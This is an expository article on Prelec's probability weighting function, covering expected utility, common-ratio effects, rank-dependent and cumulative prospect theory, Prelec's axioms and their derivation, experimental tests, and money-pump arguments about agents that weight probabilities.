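# Prelec's probability weighting function in models of risky choice

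## Why some models of choice weight probabilities

Prelec's probability weighting function is a formula for how people weigh stated probabilities when they choose between gambles. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived it from assumptions about preferences. In its simplest form, it replaces a probability p with a weight, w(p) = exp(-(-ln p)^α), where α lies between 0 and 1. A 1% chance of a prize then gets a weight above 1%, and a 90% chance gets a weight below 90%. The formula predicts choices only as part of a larger model, usually rank-dependent utility or cumulative prospect theory. Economists and psychologists built those models because expected utility, the standard theory of choice, incorrectly predicts some simple choices.

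### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The simplest way to value a gamble is by its expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. This works badly for a lottery that pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on for n steps. Each step adds $1, so the expected value is $n, but people will usually pay no more than $4 for a ticket, however large n is. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, recounts Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 proposal to convert money into utility before taking the average. Bernoulli used the logarithm, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the lottery's value approaches $4 as n grows.

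Expected utility is the general form of this idea. If a gamble pays x1 with probability p1, x2 with probability p2 and so on, its value is

EU = p1·u(x1) + p2·u(x2) + … + pn·u(xn)

and the person picks the gamble with the highest value. The utility function u may bend in any way that fits the person. The probabilities, by contrast, enter exactly as they stand, so a rise in the chance of a prize from 0 to 1% is worth as much as a rise from 99% to 100%.

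The classic reason for thinking that preferences should follow this rule is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) builds on. Preferences fit the rule, for some function u, exactly when they satisfy three conditions: the person can rank all gambles in a consistent order, a technical continuity condition holds, and so does the independence axiom. Suppose someone likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B. Independence requires them to like "A with probability λ, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability λ, otherwise C", for every gamble C and every λ above zero, and the converse must also hold. The rationale is that C is the same on both sides, so it should not affect the comparison.

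### Choices that no utility function allows

*Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) takes as its starting example a pair of problems that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, based on an earlier challenge by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the first problem, 95 people chose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure 3,000. In the second, 95 people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% of them chose the chance of 4,000.

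Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The two majority choices then require:

- Sure 3,000 over the 80% chance: u(3,000) > 0.80·u(4,000).
- 20% chance over the 25% chance: 0.20·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000), and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.80·u(4,000) > u(3,000).

These contradict each other for any utility function u, because the amounts of money are the same in both problems and only the probabilities differ. The choices violate independence, because the gambles with the small chances are the original two options, each mixed with a 75% chance of getting nothing.

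This reversal is called the common-ratio effect because both probabilities of winning are multiplied by the same factor (here, a quarter). In Prelec's version, which needs no arithmetic, someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 might still prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for $300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for $100,000. One chance in a million feels much the same as two, whereas a coin toss feels very different from certainty.

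Two majorities do not by themselves show that any one person was inconsistent, but if the same 95 people answered both problems, at least 45% of them must have made both majority choices. In a related test reported in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing between 30 and 35, and $75,000 above 35. Most (68%) chose the sure $25,000. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 for a change below 30 from both options. Under independence, this should not change anyone's choice, but 77% now preferred the bet on $75,000. At the individual level, 53% of the managers made both of these choices and so violated the axiom. Economists still dispute how far the common-ratio effect in particular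 reflects real preferences.

### Weighting each probability, and what goes wrong

Bernoulli had transformed the money. The obvious next move is to transform the probabilities too. Write (x, p) for a simple prospect, a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, and give it the value

V(x, p) = w(p)·v(x)

Here v is the value function, the subjective worth of the outcome, with v(0) = 0. The weighting function w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The majority choices in the 3,000/4,000 problems are now consistent as long as

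w(0.80)/w(1) < v(3,000)/v(4,000) < w(0.20)/w(0.25)

Under expected utility, both outer ratios equal 0.80, so the middle ratio cannot lie between them. A curved w can make the outer ratios differ. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1-p)^γ)^(1/γ) to experimental data. Their median estimate for gains was γ = 0.61, with a value function v(x) = x^0.88. With these estimates, the three ratios are about 0.61, 0.78 and 0.90, so the model predicts both majority choices.

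When a gamble has more than one prize, weighting each outcome's probability separately and adding up the weighted values, as the economist Jagdish Handa proposed in 1977, can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose w is Tversky and Kahneman's curve, where w(0.5) is about 0.42, and v(x) = x for simplicity. A coin toss that pays $101 on heads and $100 on tails is better than $100 for sure, because it never pays less and might pay a dollar more. But its separately weighted value is 0.42·101 + 0.42·100, which is less than 85, while the sure $100 has a value of 100, so the model predicts that a person would choose the sure $100.

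Wakker shows where the error comes from by gradually changing one payoff. As the $101 falls towards $100, the value of the coin toss falls slightly, as it should. When the two payoffs become equal, they form a single outcome with probability 1. The total weight then rises from 0.84 to 1, and the value jumps to 100 even though the gamble has become worse. With small probabilities, combining the payoffs lowers the value instead. On the same curve, w(0.1) is about 0.19 and w(0.2) only about 0.26, so a 10% chance of $100 plus a separate 10% chance of $99 has a value near 37, while a 20% chance of $100 has a value of 26.

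In both examples the person picks a stochastically dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance for some level. Few theorists were willing to accept a model that ranks an obviously dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, and people do not choose dominated gambles when they can see the dominance. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory handled gambles with two positive outcomes and no chance of zero differently, which avoided the problem in the coin-toss example, but it had the same weakness in general. To deal with this, they added an "editing phase" in which people discard visibly dominated options before valuing the rest.

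### Weighting by rank

John Quiggin, one of several people who had written to the *Journal of Political Economy* to point out Handa's mistake, proposed a better fix. Quiggin (2022) recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that his new model came from the idea that an outcome's weight should depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Suppose someone's wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, and they also have a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. The chance of earning exactly $20,439.72 is also about 1 in 100,000. It would be odd for the person to give that middling wage the same weight as the million.

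Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, turned this into the model now known as rank-dependent utility. It applies w to the probability of getting an outcome *or better*. The decision weight of an outcome is then a difference:

weight of x = w(chance of x or better) − w(chance of strictly better than x)

A gamble pays $300, $200 or $100, each with probability 1/3. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, w(1/3) = 0.336 and w(2/3) = 0.513.

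| Outcome | Probability | Chance of this or better | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.336 − 0 = 0.336 |
| $200 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.513 − 0.336 = 0.177 |
| $100 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 − 0.513 = 0.487 |

Three equally likely outcomes get quite different weights. The middle outcome's weight is about half its probability, and the worst outcome gets nearly half of the total weight. With v(x) = x, the gamble's value is about $185, compared with an expected value of $200.

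The weights add up to 1, because each w that one row subtracts reappears in the next. Dominance also holds, and the reason is easiest to see after regrouping the sum in the way the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes it. Start from the worst outcome and climb:

V = v(100) + w(2/3)·[v(200) − v(100)] + w(1/3)·[v(300) − v(200)]

Each step up in value is positive and is multiplied by the weighted chance of reaching that level. A dominating gamble has at least as high a chance of reaching each level as the gamble it dominates. Since w is increasing, none of its multipliers can be lower, so its total cannot be lower. The coin toss between $101 and $100 now has a value of 100 + 0.42·1 = 100.42, and the person accepts the chance of an extra dollar.

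Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1992, applies this procedure separately to gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as the person's present wealth. It applies a function w+ to the chance of "this or better" for gains, and a function w− to the chance of "this or worse" for losses. In a game where you roll a die and win the number shown in dollars if it is even, but pay that amount if it is odd, the $6 prize has the weight w+(1/6), the $4 prize w+(1/3) − w+(1/6), and the $2 prize w+(1/2) − w+(1/3). The $5 loss has the weight w−(1/6), and the weights of the smaller losses follow in the same way. When a gamble has both gains and losses, as this one does, the weights need not sum to 1.

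The value function in this theory flattens out in both directions from the reference point and is steeper for losses than for gains. By the median estimate, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. People accepted a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if they could win at least about $202.

Applying one "or better" ranking to gains and losses together fits the data worse, though it would be simpler. It implies that anyone who weights a 50% chance of a gain below one half must weight a 50% chance of a loss above one half. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that all 25 of their subjects weighted both below one half. The cumulative theory always respects dominance, so it cannot explain why people sometimes choose dominated gambles when the wording hides the dominance.

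### The shape of the curve and the fourfold pattern

The estimated weighting function looks like a backwards S. It is steep near 0, shallow in the middle and steep again near 1. Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape by diminishing sensitivity, which means that people are less sensitive to a change in probability the further it is from impossibility or certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, matters more to them than raising it from 30% to 40%. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 example was Russian roulette, where most people would pay far more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three.

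A pair of choices that Prelec reported in 1990 shows that w starts steeply, without assuming anything about the shape of v. Most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. They also preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 combined with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. With rank-dependent weights, v cancels and the two preferences together imply that w(0.02) − w(0.01) > w(0.34) − w(0.33), so the step from 1% to 2% adds more weight than the step from 33% to 34%.

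Tversky and Kahneman's main data came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The researchers used the point where the student switched between the two to calculate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. A person is risk seeking for a gamble if their certainty equivalent is above its expected value, and risk averse if it is below. Tversky and Kahneman called the pattern they found the fourfold pattern. The last column of the table covers all gambles of each kind, where "low" means a probability of at most 10% and "high" means at least 50%.

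| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | low-probability gains: 78% risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | high-probability gains: 88% risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | low-probability losses: 80% risk averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | high-probability losses: 87% risk seeking |

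This pattern lets one theory explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Overweighting a small probability makes an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening, while underweighting a large probability makes a likely prize less attractive and a likely loss less frightening. The value function alone would give the wrong values for small chances. With v(x) = x^0.88 and no weighting, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth about $3.30. The fitted curve raises that to about $10, which is above the expected value of $5 but still below the $14 that the students gave.

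Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. The sample was small, and the students received a flat $25 rather than the results of their choices. Tversky and Kahneman do, though, cite a 1989 study by Colin Camerer in which several hundred people answered in much the same way whether or not they played for real. Individual answers were also noisy. When students saw the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

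Very small probabilities are a harder problem for the curve. A 1978 study of insurance by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, cited by al-Nowaihi and Dhami, held the expected loss constant while making the loss rarer and larger. Below a certain probability, people largely stopped buying cover, even at subsidised prices, which is the opposite of overweighting. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that people may either greatly overweight a tiny chance or ignore it, and they recommended their formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

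They had chosen that formula for convenience, because it has a single parameter and fits well, but it does not explain why people's weights should follow this curve rather than another. Prelec listed four properties that such a function needs: it lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for large ones, crosses the diagonal at about 1/3 rather than 1/2, is concave at first and then convex, and treats gains and losses alike. A utility function usually has to satisfy only one condition, concavity. Each of the four properties is logically independent of the common-ratio effect. Prelec therefore asked which assumptions about preferences, built on the common-ratio effect, would produce a curve of this shape.

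## Prelec's axioms and the curve they produce

### Compound invariance

Prelec's main assumption says how one common-ratio pattern carries over to others. Prelec starts with someone who makes two judgments:

- $10,000 for sure is exactly as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000.
- A 1/2 chance of $10,000 is exactly as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000.

An expected-utility maximiser who agrees with the first judgment would need a 1/4 chance of $30,000 in the second. This person accepts 1/6, so a drop from certainty to 1/2 matters as much to them as a drop from 1/2 to 1/6. If they value a simple prospect at w(p)·v(x), the first judgment means that v(10,000)/v(30,000) = w(1/2), and the second that the same ratio equals w(1/6)/w(1/2). Equating the two expressions eliminates v and gives w(1/2)² = w(1/6).

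Now suppose the person has to win twice in a row, which squares every probability. Some sure amount, $x, is as good to the person as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. (If v is a power function, x is about 4,850.) Prelec's axiom, compound invariance, requires a 1/4 chance of $x to be as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. The same pattern must hold for any number of wins in a row.

In general form, write ~ for "is exactly as good as". If (x, p) ~ (y, q) and (x, r) ~ (y, s), then for any prizes x′ and y′ and any whole number N,

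(x′, p^N) ~ (y′, q^N) implies (x′, r^N) ~ (y′, s^N)

Expected utility satisfies this too, so the axiom weakens the standard theory without contradicting it.

### From the axiom to the formula

The derivation needs only the case where one probability appears in both judgments, as 1/2 does in the example. If (x, p) ~ (y, q) and (x, q) ~ (y, r), then w(q)² = w(p)·w(r). Compound invariance then implies that w(q^N)² = w(p^N)·w(r^N).

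Two substitutions simplify this. Let t = −ln p, which is 0 for a certain prize and grows without limit as the prize becomes less likely. Raising p to the power N multiplies t by N. Then let h(t) = ln w(e^−t), which turns products of weights into sums. With t1, t2 and t3 standing for p, q and r, the axiom becomes:

if h(t2) = ½[h(t1) + h(t3)], then h(N·t2) = ½[h(N·t1) + h(N·t3)]

So h(t2) is halfway between h(t1) and h(t3), and this remains true when t1, t2 and t3 are all multiplied by N. Because w is increasing, it also remains true when they are divided by N, which extends the rule from whole numbers to fractions. Continuity extends it to every positive multiplier.

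There is a familiar parallel with money. If h were a utility function and t a payoff, t2 would be the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between t1 and t3, and the rule would say that doubling both payoffs doubles the certainty equivalent. Only power and logarithmic utility functions behave like this. Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound invariance implies prospect theory for simple prospects*, show that the two results are the same theorem with different variables. Prelec took the solutions from a 1966 book by the mathematician János Aczél. There are two, with constants A, B and C:

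- h(t) = A·ln t + B, which gives w(p) = e^B·(−ln p)^A. If A is positive, w falls as p rises. If A is negative, w goes to infinity as p approaches 1. Neither can be a weighting function.
- h(t) = A·t^C + B, which gives w(p) = exp(A(−ln p)^C + B). For w to increase, A and C must have opposite signs. A positive A with a negative C again sends w to infinity near p = 1, so A must be negative and C positive.

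Rename C as α and −A as β. Since w(1) = 1, B must be 0, and the result is

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), with α and β both positive

For the person in the example, w(1/2)² = w(1/6) becomes 2(ln 2)^α = (ln 6)^α, so α is about 0.73. If the axiom holds only for probabilities below 1, the factor e^B can stay in the formula with a value below 1, and the curve then jumps up at certainty.

### What the other axioms add

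Compound invariance alone allows α > 1, which would reverse the common-ratio effect, and α = 1, where the formula reduces to p^β and the effect disappears. Subproportionality rules out both. Under this axiom, if a smaller, likelier prize is exactly as good as a larger, less likely one, cutting both probabilities by the same factor always makes the larger prize the better option. This requires ln w to be a strictly convex function of ln p. In terms of t, ln w is −β·t^α, which is strictly convex only when α is below 1.

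The last axiom, diagonal concavity, fixes β at 1. It requires the curve to be concave where it lies above the diagonal and convex where it lies below, so the curve must change from concave to convex where it crosses the diagonal. The two-parameter curve crosses where −ln p = β^(1/(1−α)), and it inflects at that point only if β = 1. This gives the one-parameter form, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), which crosses and inflects at p = 1/e, about 0.37, for every α below 1. The slope there is α, the lowest on the curve.

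Diagonal concavity has the weakest intuitive support of the three. Prelec illustrates it with a person who has ten sweepstakes tickets for $100,000 and can swap each ticket for a 10% chance of $50. The axiom rules out refusing to swap one ticket, agreeing to swap two, and refusing to swap all ten. Prelec calls that pattern only "faintly implausible". The axiom also needs the full rank-dependent model, because it concerns gambles with two prizes. The two-parameter form needs only the valuation w(p)·v(x) for simple prospects.

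Prelec collected published estimates that used other formulas, and those curves crossed the diagonal at probabilities from 0.30 to 0.39. George Wu and Richard Gonzalez used five series of paired choices to locate the inflection point without assuming any formula for w or v. It fell between 0.32 and 0.40 in four of the series and at 0.15 in the fifth.

Prelec also considered extending the first pair of judgments by multiplying all the probabilities by a common factor instead of raising them to a power. Combined with subproportionality, this produces a curve that jumps at zero, so even a vanishingly small chance keeps a substantial weight. A looser condition keeps most of the results without fixing a formula. In Prelec's curve, raising any probability to the power 2^(1/α), about 2.9 when α = 0.65, squares its weight. If this power can vary but must exceed 2 by some minimum amount, the curve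 must still start above the diagonal, cross it once and end below it. The general shape therefore depends less on compound invariance than the exact formula does.

### The curve in numbers

Prelec plotted the one-parameter form with α = 0.65, which lies close to several earlier empirical curves.

| Probability p | Weight w(p) | w(p)/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | about 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 6.7 |
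| 0.10 | 0.179 | 1.8 |
| 0.37 (1/e) | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.793 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.96 |

Raising a probability from one in a million to two in a million increases its weight by only about 20%, whereas raising it from one half to certainty more than doubles the weight. Prelec's lottery-ticket example relied on this contrast.

The curve also reproduces the 3,000/4,000 reversal even with a linear value function, v(x) = x. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,743, which is less than 3,000 for sure, but a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,024, which is more than the 871 for a 25% chance of 3,000.

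Curving the value function does not remove the fourfold pattern either. If v(x) = x^σ, the certainty equivalent of a simple prospect, as a fraction of the prize, is exp(−(β/σ)(−ln p)^α). This is another Prelec curve with the same α, so it still starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and changing σ only moves the point where it crosses.

Raising both w and v to the same power changes β and σ but does not change the ranking of simple prospects. Choices between simple prospects therefore determine α but not β, as Bleichrodt and colleagues note. Separating β from the curvature of v requires at least one comparison that involves a gamble with two prizes.

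### Equivalent axioms and two-stage gambles

Compound invariance is awkward to test. It involves four judgments, and the answers to the earlier ones set the questions for the later ones, so errors build up. In 2001 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simpler condition, reduction invariance, which uses two-stage gambles. Write ((x, p), q) for a q chance of getting to play (x, p). If ((x, p), q) ~ (x, r), reduction invariance requires

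((x, p^N), q^N) ~ (x, r^N) for N = 2 and N = 3

Suppose people value such gambles one stage at a time, so that ((x, p), q) is worth w(q)·w(p)·v(x). Then the condition again means that a relation between weights still holds when all the probabilities are raised to the same power, and it leads to the same formula. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed a third axiom, power invariance, in 2006. It uses the same probability at every stage but requires gambles with three stages as well as two. They show that all three axioms are equivalent if people value gambles in this way.

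None of them requires people to multiply the probabilities correctly. That stronger condition is reduction of compound lotteries, under which ((x, p), q) ~ (x, pq), so that w(p)·w(q) = w(pq). In Prelec's formula this means

(−ln p)^α + (−ln q)^α = (−ln p − ln q)^α

which holds for all probabilities only when α = 1. When α is below 1, the left side is larger and the two-stage gamble is worth less than its one-stage equivalent. Someone with α = 0.65 who must win two coin tosses in a row values the gamble like a single chance of about 13%, although the true chance is 25%.

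Prelec's original derivation took the valuation w(p)·v(x) as given. The 2013 paper by Bleichrodt and colleagues, with Prelec as a co-author, removed this assumption. The new proof starts with a consistent and continuous ranking of simple prospects that respects dominance, and adds compound invariance for N = 1, 2 and 3. The case N = 1 requires that if q is the midpoint between p and r when measured with one pair of prizes, it must also be the midpoint when measured with another. This seemingly trivial condition is enough to imply that people weigh prizes and probabilities separately.

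A numerical example in the paper shows what the higher powers add. On Prelec's curve with α = 0.65, the midpoint between 90% and 10% is 38%, and the midpoint between the cubes of those probabilities is the cube of 38%, about 5.5%, as compound invariance requires. Tversky and Kahneman's curve looks similar on a graph and has almost the same first midpoint, 39%, but its midpoint between the cubes is 2.4%, not the 5.9% that the axiom requires.

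Under the stronger theorem, compound invariance implies that prizes can be separated from probabilities, so evidence against the separation also counts against the axiom. Several experiments have found that people's weighting is more curved when the stakes are high, which a single w cannot capture. Bleichrodt and colleagues also cite a direct test by Pavlo Blavatskyy that rejected the separation.

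### A test of reduction invariance

Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016) ran *An experimental test of reduction invariance* with 79 students in Rotterdam, fifteen years after Luce called for such a test. They excluded one student, who had preferred a certain €0 to a chance of winning €200. One of their gambles paid €200 only if two events, with chances of 82% and 67%, both happened. Asking directly for the equivalent single probability would have invited students to multiply the two numbers. The researchers therefore used series of choices to find certainty equivalents for twelve two-stage gambles and six one-stage gambles, and worked out the matching probabilities by interpolation. They tested each of four starting gambles twice, once with its probabilities squared and once with them cubed, for a total of eight tests.

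For all eight tests pooled, the Bayes factor was 5.34 in favour of reduction invariance, meaning the data were about five times as likely if the axiom held as if people deviated from it systematically. On the scale the researchers used, this counts as "some evidence". Individually, six tests gave little evidence either way, one gave some support for the axiom, and one of the tests with cubed probabilities gave very strong evidence against it, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Of the 78 students, 35 (45%) fitted the axiom with both squares and cubes. That was the largest group, but the criterion was lenient because a student failed only by deviating in the same direction in at least three tests out of four.

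The results for reduction of compound lotteries are harder to fit with Prelec's curve. As a group, the students clearly violated reduction, although 60% of them individually behaved roughly in line with it. Those who deviated nearly always valued the two-stage gamble more than its one-stage equivalent. If α is below 1 and people value the gamble one stage at a time, they should have valued it less. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy gambling twice, but they also cite a 2015 experiment with more complex gambles in which people preferred the one-stage version. The model seems to leave out something about how people value two-stage gambles.

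### Do common-ratio effects reflect preferences?

Subproportionality has become the most disputed axiom, because noise in people's choices could produce a common-ratio effect even if they maximise expected utility. Suppose someone slightly prefers a sure amount to a gamble but sometimes chooses by mistake, and picks the sure amount 80% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the noise is normally distributed and stays the same size, the person now picks the safer option only about 58% of the time. This shift looks like a common-ratio effect even though the person's preference has not changed.

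McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this by asking for valuations instead of choices. One task measures the sure amount that a participant considers as good as, say, an 80% chance of a prize. The other measures the amount that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of the same prize. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal apart from noise. An online experiment with 900 participants found no systematic common ratio preference. The researchers then gave the same participants ordinary paired choices and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect even in people whose valuations showed no such preference.

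Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that valuations are also unreliable when choices are noisy. If the utility function is curved and the noise is like that in the 80% example, people who obey expected utility can produce almost any pair of average valuations. They prefer to ask whether the *majority* choice changes, because this kind of noise can pull 80% down towards 50% but not below it. In a 2023 survey of 143 experiments, the majority switched in the common-ratio direction in 41% of them and in the opposite direction in 7%.

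This test also depends on an assumption about noise. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both problems, but always choose it in the first and choose at random in the second. If everyone else always takes the risk, the share choosing the safer option falls from two thirds to one third, even though everyone's preferences obey expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for this much noise can rarely reject expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments with people who weight probabilities. The test that allows for this noise rejected expected utility in 3 of them, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

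In the choice data of McGranaghan and colleagues, however, common-ratio effects and reverse effects are equally frequent under the majority test, at 10% each. The choice of gambles may explain part of the difference. Earlier researchers mostly used pairs in which the sure amount was close to the gamble's expected value, where a reversal is most likely. For a person with a moderately curved weighting function, Echenique and Tserenjigmid found reversals in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Probability weighting can therefore be real even when reversals are rare, and the high count in the older literature is partly due to the gambles researchers chose.

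Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues took a different approach, using repeated choices and response times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, they had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of gambles, 11 times each. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. If someone chooses one option more often, and the speed of their choices meets a further condition, then any model in a wide class must give that option the higher utility to fit the data, whatever the shape of the noise. The condition held in almost 90% of cases, and common-ratio reversals appeared "quite often" among the preferences it revealed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the earlier evidence was inconclusive but say that noise cannot explain theirs.

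This last result is the best evidence that some people really have common-ratio preferences, because it does not depend on one particular model of noise. It does not show that most people have them for most gambles, and the 2024 valuations suggest that the average effect may be small. That finding would change the claim that α is below 1 for people in general, but the formula could still hold, because compound invariance gives the two-parameter curve even without subproportionality.

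### Very small probabilities

Prelec's curve is infinitely steep near zero, so w(p)/p grows without limit as p shrinks. Prelec saw this as an advantage, because it captures the difference in kind between an impossible event and an improbable one. al-Nowaihi and Dhami see it as the formula's main failing, because people often ignore very small risks. Besides the insurance experiments, in which people stopped buying cover against rare losses, they cite drivers who run red lights. Doing so saves a minute at most and risks death, yet drivers do it often enough to cause an estimated 260,000 accidents a year in the United States. Before seat belts became compulsory there, only 10–20% of motorists wore them. These everyday cases are weaker evidence than the insurance experiments, because drivers may think their own risk is lower than average, whereas the experimenters stated the probabilities.

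A curve with α above 1 would be flat near zero, but it would also underweight moderately small chances and overweight large ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. To avoid this, al-Nowaihi and Dhami join three Prelec curves end to end, with α below 1 in the middle section and above 1 in the outer two. If the middle section has α = 0.65 and β = 1, and the lower section has α = 2 and covers probabilities below 1%, the lower section needs a β of about 0.13 for the two to meet. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is still overweighted, but anything below about 1 in 2,600 is underweighted, and the weight of one in a million falls from 0.004 to about 3 in 100 billion. The upper section similarly gives events near certainty a weight very close to 1.

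This composite function has its own axiom, a version of power invariance that applies separately within each range of probabilities. But it has six parameters, while Prelec's has one or two, and the points where its sections meet depend on them. A single composite curve also cannot describe everyone. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite evidence that some people dismiss a rare disaster because it is so unlikely, while others think mainly about how bad it would be.

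## Whether an agent that weights probabilities can be exploited

### A money pump for the common-ratio effect

An agent that shows the common-ratio effect can prefer one option before a chance event and the other after it. This makes it vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain or with a dominated gamble.

Suppose an agent has Prelec's one-parameter curve with α = 0.65, and v(x) = x. It has a 25% chance of reaching a stage that pays 3,000, and otherwise gets nothing.

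1. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to replace the 3,000 with an 80% chance of 3,990. Overall, that is a 20% chance of 3,990, which the agent values at 1,021. Its present holding is worth 871, so it accepts.
2. If the agent reaches the stage, the exploiter offers a sure 2,980 in exchange for the 80% chance. The agent now values that chance at 2,736, so it accepts again.

The agent ends with a 25% chance of 2,980, which its starting position dominates. An exploiter could take much more by offering less in each trade. The agent would accept the first trade for any prize above about 3,403, and would then give up an 80% chance of 3,403 for a little over 2,333.

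The pump needs three assumptions:

- The agent does not foresee the second offer, or does not foresee how it will respond.
- It reduces compound lotteries, so it treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance as a 20% chance.
- Once it reaches the stage, it disregards the 75% risk of getting nothing that it has already run.

### Dropping each assumption

Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. Such an agent knows that it would later accept the 2,980, so it refuses the first trade because it would be swapping a 25% chance of 3,000 for a 25% chance of 2,980.

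Foresight protects the agent from this pump but not from every pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes one that works because the agent looks ahead. Applied to the 3,000/4,000 gambles, it starts with an agent that has a 25% chance of reaching a stage where it will have an 80% chance of 4,000. The exploiter first promises to make no further offers if the agent accepts a prize of 3,900 instead of 4,000. If the agent refuses and reaches the stage, the exploiter will offer it a sure 3,000 for its 80% chance of 4,000. The agent predicts that it would take the 3,000, so refusing now amounts to a 25% chance of 3,000. It values that at 871 and a 20% chance of 3,900 at 998. It therefore accepts the lower prize to avoid a later choice that it dislikes in advance, although it could have kept the 4,000 prize by refusing both offers.

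Neither pump works on an agent that values gambles one stage at a time. The agent gives the two-stage gamble the weight w(0.25)·w(0.8) = 0.199 rather than w(0.2) = 0.256. The first trade in the original pump is then worth only 795, so the agent refuses it. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent is happy to end up with the sure 3,000 and has no reason to pay to avoid that outcome.

An agent that avoids exploitation this way cares about when it learns the result. It would swap its two-stage chance of 3,990 for a one-stage 20% chance of 3,200, which it values at 819, even though the chance of winning is the same and the prize is 790 lower. This is a loss only if the agent has no real reason to dislike hearing the result in two steps. It is also doubtful that people share this dislike, since the Rotterdam students tended, if anything, to prefer two-stage gambles.

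The remaining reply is to let past risks affect later preferences. Machina (1989) defended it in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises it, the agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones by conditioning on the risk it has already borne, so the two always agree. In the original pump, the agent still compares a 20% chance of 3,990, worth 1,021, with a 25% chance of 2,980, worth 865, so it keeps the gamble.

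The agent in Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice behaves the same way, but for a different reason. It chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out because that is the plan it chose. Both kinds of agent compare whole plans by their rank-dependent value. That value respects stochastic dominance, so neither agent ever carries out a dominated plan when it knows the series of choices in advance.

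### Whether keeping to the plan is rational

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that an agent should ignore the past when it chooses and should carry out its plans. Together these requirements lead to independence. If the agent ignores the past, its choice between A and B at a stage cannot depend on how likely it was to reach that stage, or on what it would have received otherwise. If it also carries out its plans, its preference between the plans "A if I reach the stage, otherwise C" and "B if I reach the stage, otherwise C" must match that choice, whatever C is. Machina and McClennen accept that an agent should carry out its plans but reject the requirement that it ignore the past.

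Gustafsson defends Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. If the agent prefers 2,980 to the gamble when the later offer comes, its earlier plan gives it no reason to refuse. The reasons for the plan concerned a risk that is now over, and Gustafsson treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. An agent might instead bind itself in advance so that it cannot accept the later offer. Gustafsson replies that the original problem does not include this option and that an exploiter could make it expensive.

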